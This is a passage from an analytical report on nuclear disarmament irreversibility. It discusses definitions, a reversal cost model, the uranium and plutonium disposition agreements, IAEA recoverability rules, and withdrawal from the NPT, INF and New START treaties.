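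A strict rule can still rest on a matter of degree if it sets a threshold, as a speed limit does. Muti and colleagues measure irreversibility by the time and resources that rearmament would take, and arguably by the risk of discovery, and an agreement could set a threshold for each. It might count a reduction as irreversible only if the state would need at least three years and some minimum sum to restore the weapons, and inspectors would notice the attempt within the first few months. Negotiators have already designed measures around a reversal time. When North Korea agreed to disable its Yongbyon nuclear complex in 2007, the aim was to make restarting it take about a year. Cliff and colleagues reasonably call this "hardly an irreversible setback", but their objection is that a year is too short, not that the measure was defined by a reversal time.

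An agreement would probably need all three thresholds. A rich state can absorb a high cost, and other states would have little time to respond if the reversal took only a week or stayed hidden until the end. The drafters would also have to decide what counts as restoring the capability. Country A could probably build one crude bomb years before it got back to 129 warheads, and its neighbours might care most about the first one. Someone would then have to estimate the reversal time, which requires knowing what material, plants and staff the state has left.

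Hajnoczi (2023), who twice served as director for disarmament in Austria's foreign ministry, doubts in *Legal Reflections on the Irreversibility of Nuclear Disarmament* that diplomats need an agreed definition. He accepts the cost-based meaning, but he regards irreversibility as a constant effort that states never complete, and thinks a broad shared vision of it is enough. Such a vision may be enough to open a negotiation, but it would not settle a dispute over whether a particular reduction met the commitment. Step 5 and action 2 leave that dispute open.

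### An illustration: when reversal pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows how cost, visibility and penalties work together. Suppose that a government reverses a disarmament step only if it expects to gain by it:

B(1 − p) − C − pS > 0

B is the benefit of having the weapons back, C is the cost of rebuilding them, and p is the chance that other states catch the government in time to stop it. S is the penalty they then impose. The government pays C whatever happens, but gets B only if nobody stops it.

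| | B | C | p | S | Expected gain from reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak measures | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 |
| Strong measures | 100 | 40 | 0.7 | 50 | 30 − 40 − 35 = −45 |

Both governments want the weapons equally, but only the one under weak measures rearms. Most of the difference comes from p, the chance of being caught. If only the cost of rebuilding rose, from 10 to 40, the government under weak measures would still expect to gain 30. If only p rose, from 0.2 to 0.7, it would expect to lose 15. Higher costs still help, because they lower the chance of catching the government in time that other states need to deter it, from just over 60% when rebuilding costs 10 to just over 40% when it costs 40.

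In practice, C and p often rise together. A state with more to rebuild takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to notice and other governments more time to act.

Disarmament measures affect B much less. If a hostile neighbour appeared and B rose to 300, even the government under strong measures would expect to gain 15, and would rearm. Cliff and colleagues similarly argue, without numbers, that if a new leadership or a grave threat turned a state in favour of nuclear weapons, the main barriers left would be technical and financial. The model is crude. Governments do not know these odds, and the model leaves out the case of a state that openly withdraws from a treaty instead of cheating.

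### Detecting a reversal and preventing it

In the model, irreversibility and verification are separate quantities, though diplomats often mention them together. C measures how hard it is to rearm, while p depends partly on whether anyone is watching. Cliff and colleagues insist on the difference because inspectors can report that a state is rearming but cannot stop it. Suppose that under strong measures inspectors were certain to detect the government rearming, but no other state would respond. The government would still get the full benefit of 100 minus the cost of 40, a gain of 60, the same as under weak measures.

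A state can also make disarmament hard to reverse while no one is monitoring it. Hajnoczi gives the example of South Africa, which eliminated its nuclear weapons on its own and had the result verified only afterwards.

Verification can still make up for some missing irreversibility, a trade-off the parties did not address in 2010. Muti and colleagues recommend that long-term inspections of a disarmed state focus on the parts of its nuclear industry that it could most easily convert back to making weapons. Verification also affects how much states are willing to destroy, because a government that doubts it would catch a cheating rival in time has a reason to keep some capacity to rearm.

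### Irreversible steps and an irreversible end state

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish irreversible steps towards disarmament from irreversibility in a world without nuclear weapons, and warn that "one does not necessarily lead to the other". A state could irreversibly destroy a thousand warheads and still not be disarmed, because it had a thousand more and the factory that made them. A state could also reach zero by dismantling its warheads and storing the pits, which would let it rearm whenever it chose.

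The VERTIC study is about the end state of disarmament, which limits how far it applies to present arsenals. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has reached even Level 1, because each still has warheads. Cliff and colleagues write that as long as a state keeps the means to make weapons, whether it reverses a reduction is mainly a matter of political will.

Steps taken early in disarmament affect how hard it is to reverse later. Suppose a new government wants nuclear weapons back a year after the state dismantled its last warhead. If the state began destroying its fissile material and closing its plants only when it dismantled that warhead, most of the material and plants would still be there. If it began decades earlier, the new government would have little to work with.

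Some people want the end state to remain partly reversible. The American writer Jonathan Schell proposed in 1984 that former nuclear powers should keep the ability to rebuild their arsenals, so that any state tempted to rearm would know that the others could quickly follow. The US National Academy of Sciences, which Cliff and colleagues cite, thought this would give states less reason to hide a few bombs as insurance, but warned that legal weapons work would give cover to illegal work and that states might rush to rearm in a crisis. Ford doubts that Schell's scheme would work, though he thinks that some reversibility can be stabilising. Norway and the United Kingdom want states to work out where irreversibility is "both practicable and desirable", rather than asking for it at every stage.

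### The definition in the 2026 joint statement

British and Norwegian officials have since tried to get more governments to agree on what irreversibility means. Their foreign ministries held dialogues on the subject in 2022 and 2023, according to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament* (2024). In August 2023, Norway delivered a statement on behalf of itself, Austria, Mexico and Britain at a preparatory meeting for the next review conference. The statement, in the UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2023), calls for a common understanding of irreversibility but does not define it. Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), delivered on behalf of 30 states, includes a definition. Norway's *Joint Statement* of the same name (2026) repeated that definition at the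 2026 review conference on behalf of 39 states. The 39 include five of the seven New Agenda states that had proposed the principle in 2000 and one nuclear-weapon state, Britain.

The 39 states understand irreversibility as "a spectrum of mutually reinforcing elements" that should make it "as difficult as possible" to rebuild nuclear capacities. Their definition is close to the VERTIC scale but covers legal, economic, social and political measures as well as technical ones. They add that "the capacity to develop nuclear weapons cannot go to zero", but that weapons themselves "can be irreversibly eliminated".

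This seems to contradict the claim that opens the same sentence, that nothing is ever truly irreversible, unless the states are talking about particular weapons. A warhead will not come back once its plutonium has gone through a reactor as fuel, so the dictionary meaning is nearly right for that warhead. How easily the state could build another is a matter of degree. The distinction is useful because it gives inspectors something definite to confirm. But a state that irreversibly scrapped its old warheads and kept its factory could still make new ones.

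"As difficult as possible" does not set a threshold either. Taken literally, it would require Level 5 and the end of civilian nuclear power. Article IV of the NPT protects civilian nuclear power, and the 39 can hardly have intended to end it. They set no time or cost for reversal, and did not say how much of one element could make up for a lack of another. They did say that states need not fully understand irreversibility before they start to disarm, which makes it harder for a nuclear-weapon state to use the missing definition as a reason to wait.

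They asked the conference only to reaffirm the principle, encourage states to exchange information on how they apply it, and set aside time to discuss it before the next conference. The 2026 conference ended without a final document, so none of these requests was met.

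## Physical irreversibility: weapons, material and factories

The VERTIC study gave few reversal times between a matter of hours and a decade. Mayhew and colleagues give times for much of that range, using a technical analysis by co-author Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at the US laboratories Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

### From the missile to the demolished plant

Mayhew and colleagues divide disarmament into nine steps and rate each step's effect on irreversibility as limited, moderate or significant. They define rearmament as making ten or more weapons, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. A state that wanted only one or two would need less time.

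The table covers one warhead and its material, from the missile onwards. The time for refitting a warhead is VERTIC's estimate, and the other times and the ratings come from Mayhew and colleagues.

| Stage | What remains | What reversal needs | Time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead taken off its missile | Warhead and missile | A crew to refit it | Hours or days | Limited |
| Warhead in monitored storage | Complete warhead | Removal under the eyes of inspectors, then refitting | No figure, but technically easy | Limited |
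| Warhead dismantled, pit stored | Intact pit | A working assembly plant | No figure, but technically easy | Limited |
| Pit crushed or melted | Plutonium metal | A factory to shape new pits | Months to a year with a working factory, several years without | Moderate |
| Material converted | Diluted plutonium or blended uranium | Recovery of the material, then new pits | At least two to five years | Significant |
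| Material used up in a reactor | Spent fuel | Extraction of plutonium from the fuel, or new material | No separate figure | Significant |
| Production plants demolished | Sites and knowledge | New plants | About five years for military plants, five to ten or more if civilian ones go too | Significant |

Every stage up to and including storing the pit rates as limited because the weapon, or at least its core, is still intact. Refitting a large force takes longer than refitting one warhead, and satellites may detect the work, which could prompt rivals to refit their own warheads. Mayhew and colleagues therefore think a government is unlikely to try it in a reasonably stable world. But a government is most likely to want its warheads back when the world has become unstable.

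States have also altered or destroyed the aircraft or missile instead of the warhead, with uneven results. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, each side had to convert some of its nuclear bombers to the other's satisfaction. Russia still worried that the United States could convert its bombers back with time and effort. The 1987 INF Treaty went further by requiring both sides to destroy missiles and the bodies of their warheads, but it let them keep the nuclear explosives from inside the warheads.

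Inspectors cannot verify dismantlement simply by looking at a pit, because its shape and weight are secret. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA that the New Agenda states wanted to widen in 2000, designed a method that would keep them secret. Instruments would measure the radiation from a closed container and show only yes or no on three points: whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The project ended in 2002, before the three parties had fully put the method into effect. Even if the instruments had worked perfectly, they would have confirmed only that the plutonium was still in its container, and its owner could still have taken it out.

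Mayhew and colleagues asked officials from three nuclear-weapon states and 14 non-nuclear-weapon states what would give them enough confidence that material had irreversibly left a weapons programme. Most of the non-nuclear-weapon states accepted both long-term storage and peaceful use if the material was under IAEA safeguards, and none accepted storage without them. Monitored storage has only a limited rating in the technical analysis, so these officials seem to have been judging how soon they would hear of a reversal rather than how hard it would be.

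Destroying the pit is the first stage that takes substantial work to reverse, because the plutonium remains but must be shaped again to exact dimensions. How long that takes depends on the state's pit factory. If it is running, the state could make an appreciable number of pits within months or a year. If it has verifiably stopped production, restarting adds months or years, and if the state has destroyed or disabled it, the delay grows to several years. 3D printing could shorten these times and make a small workshop easier to hide. Destroying pits also removes most of the secret information, so inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states could take part in later stages.

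A state that had lost both its pit factory and its plutonium could rebuild the factory while it produced new plutonium, so the total time would probably be closer to that of the slowest task than to the sum of these times. Mayhew and colleagues say only that the steps may be much harder to reverse in combination than separately. Their top rating covers both a delay of two years and a delay of more than ten, though a neighbouring government would plan quite differently for each.

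### Uranium: 500 tonnes sold as reactor fuel

Under the 1993 Highly Enriched Uranium Purchase Agreement with the United States, Russia blended 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads into low-enriched uranium and sold it as fuel for American power stations. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the deal arose from worry that weapons uranium could fall into the wrong hands after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

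Russian workers cut the uranium parts into chips, turned the chips into an oxide and then into a gas, and mixed the gas with much less enriched uranium. American monitors could not watch the dismantling or the chipping, which might have revealed weapon designs, but they could measure radiation between the steps and observe the rest, including the blending. Russian monitors watched the Americans make the fuel. The United States had for a time insisted on more intrusive checks, which Mayhew and colleagues think could have made the agreement impossible.

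The last shipment of fuel left St Petersburg on 14 November 2013 and reached Baltimore in December. The White House (2013) described the fuel as "blended down from 20,000 Russian nuclear warheads" and said it had supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity for fifteen years. The 20,000 figure is probably the 500 tonnes of uranium divided by 25 kg per warhead, not a count of actual warheads. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) more carefully calls the 500 tonnes "equivalent to approximately 20,000 nuclear warheads".

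The programme was completed partly for financial reasons. According to Centrus Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts*, the 500 tonnes became more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel uranium in a commercially financed programme worth $8 billion, at no cost to taxpayers. Centrus succeeded the company that bought the uranium, so it has an interest in a flattering account, but the basic economics are not in doubt. Blending is cheap, and power companies would have had to buy fuel anyway.

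Blending is also partly reversible. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons uranium contains about 90% uranium-235 and reactor fuel typically 4 or 5%. An enrichment plant sorts the two isotopes, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. For each kilogram of product, the work is

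SWU = V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)), and x is the fraction of uranium-235. F is the number of kilograms fed into the plant. W, which equals F − 1, is the number of kilograms left over as tails, the waste stream from which the plant has taken most of the uranium-235. F follows from the three concentrations: the difference between product and tails, divided by the difference between feed and tails. If the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, making 1 kg of 90% uranium takes:

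| Feed | Amount of feed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 SWU |
| Blended reactor fuel (4.4%) | 22 kg | 61 SWU |

A state that starts from fuel skips more than two thirds of the enrichment work, because most of the effort goes into the early part, when the plant removes most of the uranium-238. By the time the uranium reaches 4.4% uranium-235, the 218 kg of natural uranium has shrunk to 22 kg.

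A small enrichment plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need almost twelve months to produce 25 kg of weapons uranium from natural uranium, but less than four months from reactor fuel. A state that blended its weapons uranium down to fuel and stored it would have slowed its return to weapons, but it could still rearm much sooner than a state that had only natural uranium.

Burning the fuel in a reactor rules this route out, because most of the uranium-235 splits and the spent fuel is intensely radioactive. Mayhew and Sokov therefore treat the disposition as irreversible once American power reactors had used the fuel. For Russia, it arguably became irreversible earlier, when the fuel reached Baltimore, because only the United States could then have enriched it again. Spent fuel does contain some plutonium created in the reactor, which a reprocessing plant could extract, but Russia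 had none of it.

### Plutonium: 34 tonnes and a quarrel over method

There is no cheap way to make plutonium as hard to reuse in weapons as blended-down uranium. Uranium isotopes are chemically alike, so only an enrichment plant can separate them, whereas chemists can separate plutonium from almost anything mixed with it. Changing the mixture of plutonium isotopes does not rule out its use in weapons either. *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) quotes a 1997 American government assessment that found advanced nuclear powers could make reliable weapons from the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel.

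In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a practical, if imperfect, target for plutonium disposal, which became known as the spent fuel standard. Under this standard, military plutonium should end up about as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. The Academy reasoned that the world already had far more plutonium in spent fuel than in military stocks, so military plutonium in a similar state would add little to the danger.

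The United States and Russia applied the idea in the *Agreement Concerning the Management and Disposition of Plutonium* (2000). Each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. They could burn it as reactor fuel, or immobilise it by embedding it in glass or ceramic and sealing it together with highly radioactive waste. They could use another method only if both agreed in writing. At the minimum rate of two tonnes a year, the work would have taken 17 years.

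According to the State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010), the protocol removed immobilisation from the listed methods, leaving reactors or any other method the two countries agreed in writing. It also lowered the minimum rate to 1.3 tonnes a year, at which the whole amount would take about 26 years. Russia could use two fast-neutron reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes, but had to run them so that they did not produce more than they consumed.

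Both versions made part of the physical barrier temporary. They allowed each country to extract plutonium from the radioactive spent fuel, but only after it had disposed of its 34 tonnes. The amended agreement barred military use of the extracted plutonium even after the agreement itself had ended, so the protection meant to last was a legal promise rather than a physical obstacle.

The United States planned to turn its plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium, at a new plant on the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) reports that the Energy Department estimated the project's lifetime cost at $51 billion, three times the original figure. The department thought it could instead dilute the plutonium with another material and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, for $17 billion.

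In April 2016 President Vladimir Putin objected to the US plan to dilute plutonium. *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reproduces his remarks. He said dilution preserved "what is known as the breakout potential", because the United States could retrieve the plutonium, reprocess it and use it in weapons again. A spokesman for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said that only a change in the isotopes was irreversible, since anyone could undo a chemical method.

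Russia had the stronger argument about the text. The agreement required written consent for a new method, and American officials had "long acknowledged" that they would need Russian approval, according to Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US*. Dilution also lacked the barrier of intense radiation that surrounded the plutonium in both original methods.

The technical argument was weaker. Lyman and von Hippel point out that the plutonium left in Russia's reactor fuel would no longer be weapon-grade but would still work in weapons, and that Russia planned to separate it for reuse. Rosatom's test was also stricter than the agreement Russia had signed in 2000, which allowed plutonium to be sealed in glass, a method that does not change its isotopes either. Lyman and von Hippel suggested that if isotopes were the problem, the United States could import about seven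 tonnes of Japanese-owned reactor plutonium stored in Britain and mix it in. The blend would no longer count as weapon-grade under the agreement, and the United States would have to bury 41 tonnes instead of 34.

Neither side's method fully met the standard it applied to the other's. Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* reports that the Energy Department answered Russia by pointing to the effort and cost of recovering diluted plutonium. That argument treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, but the agreement did not specify how much effort was enough for a method the two sides had not yet discussed.

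Putin suspended Russia's participation in the plutonium disposal agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions of the United States". The State Department said in 2018 that both countries had missed a non-binding target to begin disposal that year, though neither had violated the agreement (ExchangeMonitor, *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says*, 2018).

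Russia formally ended the agreement in 2025. The lower house of its parliament passed a law renouncing the agreement on 8 October, the upper house approved the law on 22 October, and Putin signed it on 27 October (IPFM, *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025). Experts disagree on whether the agreement was ever in force. Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) says it took effect in 2011, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) says it never did, because Russia never officially published the law ratifying it.

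In his 2016 decree, Putin ordered that the plutonium covered by the agreement not be used for weapons or any other military purpose. IPFM notes that the 2025 law does not mention this decree, so the order appears to have outlasted the agreement, although its legal status is unclear and a new decree could cancel it. Physically, most or all of the Russian plutonium is probably still as usable as it was in 2000.

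The United States has since abandoned dilution as well. A presidential order of May 2025 halted it, except for what the government owes South Carolina by law. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) began negotiating with five companies that want to use nearly 20 tonnes of the surplus in advanced reactors. If the companies succeed, the plutonium will go through a reactor, roughly as Russia had asked, but without Russian monitors to confirm it. South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) opposes the plan because the cancelled programme would have buried 40 tonnes and the reactors are untested. This plutonium will also remain available for weapons until somebody builds and runs the reactors.

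### The IAEA's test: "practically irrecoverable"

Since before the NPT existed, the IAEA has had to decide how hard nuclear material must be to recover before inspectors can stop checking it. Its rule is that safeguards can end once material is "practically irrecoverable". Mayhew and colleagues recount that, in discussions in 1964, member states observed that recovery might be "technically feasible but economically unacceptable", and argued that the test should take account of economics as well as technology.

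The IAEA has never attached a number to the rule. Mayhew and Sokov think the omission was probably deliberate, but others later tried to supply one. Consultants who met in 1989 could not settle what "uneconomic to recover" meant in practice, or how to deal with waste whose plutonium content varied widely with the type of source fuel. Two IAEA officials, Abdul Fattah and Nikolai Khlebnikov, proposed technical criteria in 1991 but conceded in the same article that no universal set could cover every form, quantity, concentration and composition of waste.

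It is hard to set a limit below which inspections can end. A drum of waste containing one gram of plutonium is useless to a bomb maker, but ten thousand such drums contain 10 kg, which is enough for a bomb. A limit on concentration would treat the single drum and the ten thousand alike, while a limit on the total would keep inspectors monitoring waste that nobody could profitably process. If the limit were published, a state would also know exactly how far it had to dilute its material to end inspections.

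Whether material is recoverable also depends on who owns it. A country with a reprocessing plant could recover plutonium that a country without one could not, and a government desperate for a weapon would pay more than any business would. The IAEA already considers a country's nuclear industry when it plans inspections there, so it could do the same when it judges whether material is recoverable. But two governments could then dispose of plutonium in the same way and receive different verdicts. Mayhew and colleagues expect that the five nuclear-weapon states may insist on uniform rules instead.

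By this test, the diluted American plutonium would be a hard case. Recovering it would be expensive, and the United States has plenty of other plutonium to use first, but 34 tonnes in one repository is a far richer source than ordinary nuclear waste. Case-by-case judgement works tolerably well for the IAEA because the agency is independent. The United States and Russia had no independent body to decide for them. Their agreement set up a joint commission to settle disputes, but it could decide only by consensus.

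### Plants: Marcoule and Pierrelatte

The final stage on the scale is to demolish the plants that make the material. France has done the most at this stage. It made plutonium for its weapons at Marcoule and highly enriched uranium at Pierrelatte, both in southern France, and closed the military plants in the 1990s. The €6 billion it reported to the 2015 review conference is what it was willing to spend on giving up these plants, which doesn't show how much it would have to spend to replace them.

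France relied on openness instead of formal inspection. It declared the dismantling irreversible at the 2010 review conference and arranged visits for diplomats from the Conference on Disarmament, independent experts and foreign journalists. The officials whom Mayhew and colleagues consulted broadly considered the declaration sufficient. When North Korea blew up its nuclear test site at Punggye-ri in 2018, it invited only journalists and did not declare the destruction irreversible. Other governments now suspect it of rebuilding the site.

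The French case is probably less irreversible than it looks. Mayhew and colleagues estimate that losing all military enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and plutonium-producing reactors adds about five years to rearmament, but less in a country with a substantial civilian industry. France has one of the largest in the world, including a commercial enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant at La Hague. If it wanted more weapons material, it would probably adapt these plants instead of rebuilding Marcoule. To rule that out, France would have to give up plants that supply its power stations, and Mayhew and colleagues expect countries that depend on nuclear power to resist such a demand.

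Even a "demolished" facility may be partly intact. In American–Russian treaties, eliminating a facility usually meant removing whatever it could not function without, while the rest of the site could stand empty or serve another purpose. This is sensible, because tearing down ordinary buildings such as offices would be a waste of money. But a new facility could use the remaining roads, power lines and buildings. The parties to any new agreement would have to specify which equipment must be removed.

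### New production and knowledge

Physical measures work on things that already exist. Burning 500 tonnes of Russian uranium did not stop anyone from enriching more, and enrichment capacity is growing. China's state nuclear company began building two large enrichment plants in late 2024 and may start running them as early as the end of 2026, according to *China to operate two more large enrichment plants* (Zhang, 2026). It commissioned two others in 2023. Such plants can enrich uranium for power stations or weapons, so whatever their intended use, they shorten the time China would need to replace any uranium it gave up.

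The United States is reviving pit production. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) reports that the agency in charge of American warheads is looking for ways to speed this up, even though a panel of scientists advising the government found that the plutonium in existing weapons is ageing slowly and gives no reason to doubt their performance. The South Carolina Environmental Law Project estimates that one of the new factories will cost $30 billion. That factory will occupy the unfinished MOX plant at Savannah River, which the United States began building to turn surplus pits into reactor fuel.

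Physical measures cannot remove knowledge either. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, started with almost no knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons and virtually no nuclear industry, yet it produced the first ones in about four years. Few governments could match that all-out effort, however.

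## Legal irreversibility: treaties, safeguards and withdrawal

Physical measures cannot prevent the making of new weapons and material, but a treaty can forbid it. A disarmament step counts as legally irreversible only if it is required by a binding rule that does not expire and from which no party can lawfully withdraw.

| Treaty | Binding? | Expiry | Lawful exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
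| NPT (1968) | Yes | None since 1995 | Three months' notice | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Yes | None for the ban, 13 years for inspections | Six months' notice | Ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew |
| New START (2010) | Yes | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months' notice | Expired in February 2026 |

All three treaties let their parties withdraw on nearly the same terms. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms control agreements, finds that most such treaties contain the NPT's "extraordinary events" clause. The clause lets a government decide for itself, without a court's agreement, whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving.

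Governments have used the clause for different reasons. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that limited missile defences. It cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups, and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. When it left the INF Treaty in 2019, it did so on the grounds that Russia had broken that treaty.

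### The NPT and North Korea

A state leaving the NPT must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain which events it considers extraordinary. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, so North Korea's status remains unclear.

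Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work at the time, later accepted that nobody could deny a party the right to leave, because Article X grants it, so he looked for ways to discourage leaving. As Ford recounts, Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance that would give the IAEA wider inspection rights in any state found to be breaking its safeguards obligations. Congress had already set a more ambitious goal after North Korea's first notice of withdrawal. A provision of the U.S. Code (1994) calls for the NPT's parties to agree on safeguards "in perpetuity" and on new limits to the right to withdraw, but they have agreed on neither.

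The NPT's withdrawal clause hardly matters for the five nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty never forbade them to have nuclear weapons and would not clearly forbid them to rebuild an arsenal. If Britain scrapped its last warhead, it would still count as a nuclear-weapon state because it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and Article II's ban on making nuclear weapons would still not apply to it. South Africa had exploded no device before 1967, so when it joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs, it did so as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promised not to make any more. Apart from whatever Article VI requires, only a new treaty or an agreed change of status would legally bar a disarmed Britain from rearming.

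### The INF Treaty: missiles destroyed, ban lost

The INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried. By the mid-1991 deadline, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Nobody has rebuilt those missiles, but the treaty's ban on making new ones is no longer in force.

On paper, the ban in the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) was as firm as the destruction it required. Neither side could produce or flight-test the missiles it covered, and the ban had no end date. Each side also had to close the bases and support sites that had served the missiles, though it could convert a base for missiles the treaty allowed. Both sides kept the nuclear explosives, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes could go into other weapons.

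Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to the listed sites over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Factories posed a problem because the treaty allowed each country to make other missiles with a stage that looked like a banned one, provided the two were not interchangeable. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled such a missile, so American inspectors could monitor its gates continuously. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

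All of these inspection rights ended in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. After that, each country had to check on the other with satellites and other means of its own. This was a poor way to enforce a ban on cruise missiles, because the treaty defined their range as the distance they could fly until their fuel ran out, which a satellite photograph does not show.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* dates the first Russian tests that worried American officials to as early as 2008. The dispute centred on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports that American officials raised the matter from at least 2013, and that Russia accused the United States of violations in return. Russia's main complaint was that American missile-defence sites used the same launchers the US Navy used for Tomahawk cruise missiles.

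Mayhew and Sokov blame the treaty's collapse on the two governments' failure to use the Special Verification Commission, the body created to resolve such disputes, and warn that letting verification lapse is risky. They are probably right that inspectors would have helped. But the treaty's inspectors could visit only listed sites and sites that had once handled the banned missiles, so even continued inspections might have missed the new missile if Russia had developed it elsewhere.

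The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019 and suspended its own compliance the same day, and Russia suspended its participation in response. The treaty lapsed six months later, on 2 August. The ban should still have applied during the notice period, but neither government considered itself bound by it.

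Sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, a variant of the Tomahawk, at a range the treaty had banned. It could do this because the treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships or aircraft, so both countries had kept the designs, factories and engineers, and only had to put an existing kind of missile on a truck or trailer. By then, the ban on replacements had become more valuable than the destruction of the old missiles, most of which would have been more than thirty years old and due for replacement.

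### New START: a limit with an end date

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It did not require either country to destroy the warheads removed from its missiles, and it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Both countries could therefore keep the means to exceed the limit while the treaty was in force.

Russia also kept its legal options open. When the treaty was new, it declared that a build-up of American missile defences could count as an extraordinary event and justify withdrawal. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, replied that such a statement did not change either side's obligations. Russia did not withdraw. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension.

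Both governments said they would keep to the limits anyway. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* describes Russia's commitment as voluntary and says the United States then matched it. Without inspections, neither could be sure that the other was complying. An American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

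New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year and that Washington never formally answered. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. An American official pointed out that the United States had warheads in reserve and could deploy them if the president ordered it. By December there were still no negotiations on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had met in Shenzhen and promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

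*The Irreversibility Paradox* argues from such cases that agreements last longer when they leave states more flexibility, through exit clauses or end dates. Its own examples give this little support. The INF Treaty had no end date and lasted 31 years, while New START had one and lasted 15. Of the six agreements, the paper describes only the Biological Weapons Convention as still in force and working relatively well, and that convention has the same kind of exit clause as the INF Treaty. The convention's survival is also a poor measure of disarmament, because Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Moscow had kept an offensive biological weapons programme going ever since signing it.

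The paper argues more convincingly that most states would not sign a treaty they could never leave. But exit terms can be stricter than usual. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, a withdrawing state must wait twelve months, and if it is at war at the end of that period, it remains bound until the war is over. No nuclear-armed state has joined, but these states object to the ban itself, so their absence is little evidence of how strict an exit clause they would accept.

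### Safeguards that a state can switch off

Inspections of nuclear material raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The five nuclear-weapon states need not accept IAEA safeguards, but each has volunteered some of its civilian facilities under a voluntary-offer agreement. These agreements began as a way to reassure other states, not as disarmament measures. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that those states feared safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

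The agreements are legally binding, but they let the state take material back. Under Britain's agreement (UK government, 2018), the government gives the IAEA a list of facilities and may remove any of them from the list "at any time" for national security reasons. It may also withdraw material for the same reasons. It must notify the agency but does not need its consent.

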